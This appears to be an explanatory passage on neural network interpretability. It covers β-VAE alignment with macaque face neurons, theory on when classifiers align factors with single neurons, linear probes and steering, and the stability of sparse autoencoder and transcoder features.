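Latent traversals are easy to interpret only if the units are aligned with the factors. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether β-VAE units also correspond to single neurons in the brain. They used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of two macaques as the animals viewed 2,100 faces. They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same faces and kept the 51 most disentangled models, as ranked by a label-free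 score.

For each neuron, a lasso regression predicted the firing rate from the units of one β-VAE. The alignment score used entropy, much as DCI does, to measure how much the prediction relied on a single unit. The β-VAEs aligned with the recorded neurons about as well as random subsets of those neurons aligned with the whole population. They also scored higher than every other model tested, including ordinary VAEs, image classifiers and a handcrafted model of faces. Across all 400 β-VAEs, the alignment and disentanglement scores had a correlation of 0.96.

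To check that the real neuron axes mattered, Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of all 159, and the scores fell sharply. But the weights were all positive, so two such averages would have a correlation of about 0.64 even if the original neurons were uncorrelated. This control therefore changes the geometry as well as the axes, and a random rotation would have been a cleaner test.

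The match was good enough to reconstruct faces. The researchers had left 62 of the faces that the monkeys saw out of the β-VAEs' training data. For these, they predicted each unit's value from its single best-matching neuron and passed the predictions to the decoder. The best β-VAE needed 12 neurons, an ordinary VAE needed 27, and a plain autoencoder needed 30. A panel of 300 people judged the reconstructions from the β-VAE and the ordinary VAE about equally good, and both better than the autoencoder's.

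Another 300 people watched traversals of 11 units and chose a label for each from 17 options. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, against 12% expected by chance, but agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, so some units had no obvious name. The β-VAEs also captured only some of the ways faces differ, which Higgins and colleagues attribute to the small number of training images.

### Counterparts in other networks

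When two networks both align the same factors with single neurons, each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, so a description of a neuron in one network can be reused for the other. If the networks instead encode the factors in different rotations, their neurons do not match. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove when a classifier must become aligned and test whether interpretable neurons have closer counterparts in *Complete or Sparse*.

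Their theorem allows the input to be any invertible, continuous scrambling of the factors. It requires that:

- the class determines the distribution of the factors, which are never negative and, within a class, are independent and exponentially distributed, with the same total entropy in every class;
- the differences between classes involve all the factors, and the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are factors;
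- activity cannot be negative;
- training reaches the lowest possible classification loss and, among solutions with the same average variance within classes, the one with the least energy.

Every neuron is then a positive multiple of a different factor. The best classifier must represent the factors linearly, so neuron $j$ gives factor $i$ some weight $A_{ji}$. These weights cannot be negative, since one factor can be large while the others are near zero. If $C$ is the fixed variance within classes and $m_i$ is the mean of factor $i$ in a class, the energy is

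$$2C + 2\sum_j \sum_{i<k} A_{ji}A_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_k]$$

The second term is zero only if no neuron has two positive weights. Whittington and colleagues' theorem relies on a similar penalty for mixing.

In simulations with five factors, Zhou and Klindt obtained an MCC of 0.99 when they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, only three of ten runs reached 0.90 within a million steps. Giving the factors random signs reduced MCC to 0.05. Allowing the layer's activity to be negative made little difference, and a purely linear output still gave an MCC of 0.97. The theorem cannot explain the linear result, because rotating a linear output changes neither the classification loss nor the size of the weights. The likely cause is the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

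The factors are unknown in real networks, so the researchers automatically scored how interpretable each neuron's responses are. They then correlated this score with how closely the neuron matched any single neuron in the other system, measured by its largest absolute correlation.

| Systems | Inputs | Link between interpretability and closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Four image networks, with 384 to 4,096 neurons each | 50,000 photographs | positive for all 12 ordered pairs |
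| Three language models: GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama | 100,000 common words | positive but weaker |
| Inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, with 58 and 110 neurons | 3,200 images | 0.135 and 0.158, neither statistically significant |

The macaque correlations would explain only about 2% of the variation between neurons, and noise could produce them even if factors don't line up with single neurons, because a neuron with unreliable responses is harder to interpret and less correlated with other neurons. The results for image networks are more consistent, but they depend on the assumption that an interpretable neuron encodes a single factor.

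### What a linear map needs

When factors are mixed across neurons, a linear map gives similar access to them. If the layer's activity is $r = Mz$, where $z$ contains the factor values and $M$ is invertible, we can read factor $k$ with row $k$ of $M^{-1}$ and change it by adding a multiple of column $k$ of $M$. These two directions are the same for a rotation, but they differ in the skewed code, $r_1 = s + c$ and $r_2 = 0.1c$, where $s$ is shape and $c$ is colour. A probe reads shape with the weights (1, −10), but to edit shape alone, we should change only $r_1$. Adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity would change colour almost as much as shape.

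To find the map, a researcher needs labels or minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one factor. Both require knowing in advance which factor to look for, whereas inspecting single neurons can reveal factors nobody thought to label. Shilov and colleagues, for example, found two neurons in Llama that suppress the word "fraction".

The map must also remain correct when the data or the model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On prompts that included harmless requests with alarming words, the probes still beat a classifier given only the text. On a second set of prompts, their lead was often smaller, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The map still worked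 after the model changed, but it partly tracked whether a prompt sounded harmful rather than whether it was.

Changes within a conversation can be more serious. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual at the end. Steering (adding a multiple of a direction to the activity to change the model's behaviour) can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A map made in one context therefore needs to be checked before it is used in another.

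*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly tend to share a meaning, while those that activate it more weakly have a mix of meanings. A researcher who names a neuron after its strongest examples may therefore misread its weaker activations.

### Learning new axes

Sparse autoencoders offer a third option, which is to learn new axes that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activity $r$ into a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from them:

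$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 r + b_1), \qquad \hat r = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features. It needs no labels, although people have to name the features afterwards. Unlike a learned rotation, a sparse autoencoder can have more features than the layer has dimensions, which suits layers in superposition.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested whether such features separate four known concepts: sentiment, domain (such as news or science), voice and tense. The training data were 382,459 generated, labelled sentences, and the language models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features were sensitive to one concept, so DCI disentanglement was high, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over about ten features. Linear probes trained with labels identified the concepts much better than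 the features did, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

For each concept value, the researchers then steered the feature that correlated best with it, setting that feature to five times its highest normal activity. Probes on the model's last layer measured the effect on every concept. The selectivity score is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts.

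Changing one concept also changed others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. A score of 0.25 means that the unintended changes added up to four times the intended one, though they were spread over seven to nine values. A few features were much more selective than average. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum is a drastic intervention, so smaller edits might have fewer side effects.

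Steering two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Two features can therefore act independently while each still changes several concepts. High DCI disentanglement, even on axes learned for disentanglement, does not guarantee that an edit will change only one concept.

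The new axes also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features recurred across runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that the features that do not recur have little individual effect, and that together they span reproducible subspaces, even though the axes within those subspaces are not reproducible.

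Some of the stable axes are the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. In the later layers of many models, about half of feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These features were also the most likely to recur between training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 78% of the recurring features matched a neuron, but only 48% did in one with a million features. Larger transcoders therefore also find stable features that do not match a single neuron.

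Learned features were much better than single neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The text contained the phrase for 76% of the learned features and for almost none of the neurons.
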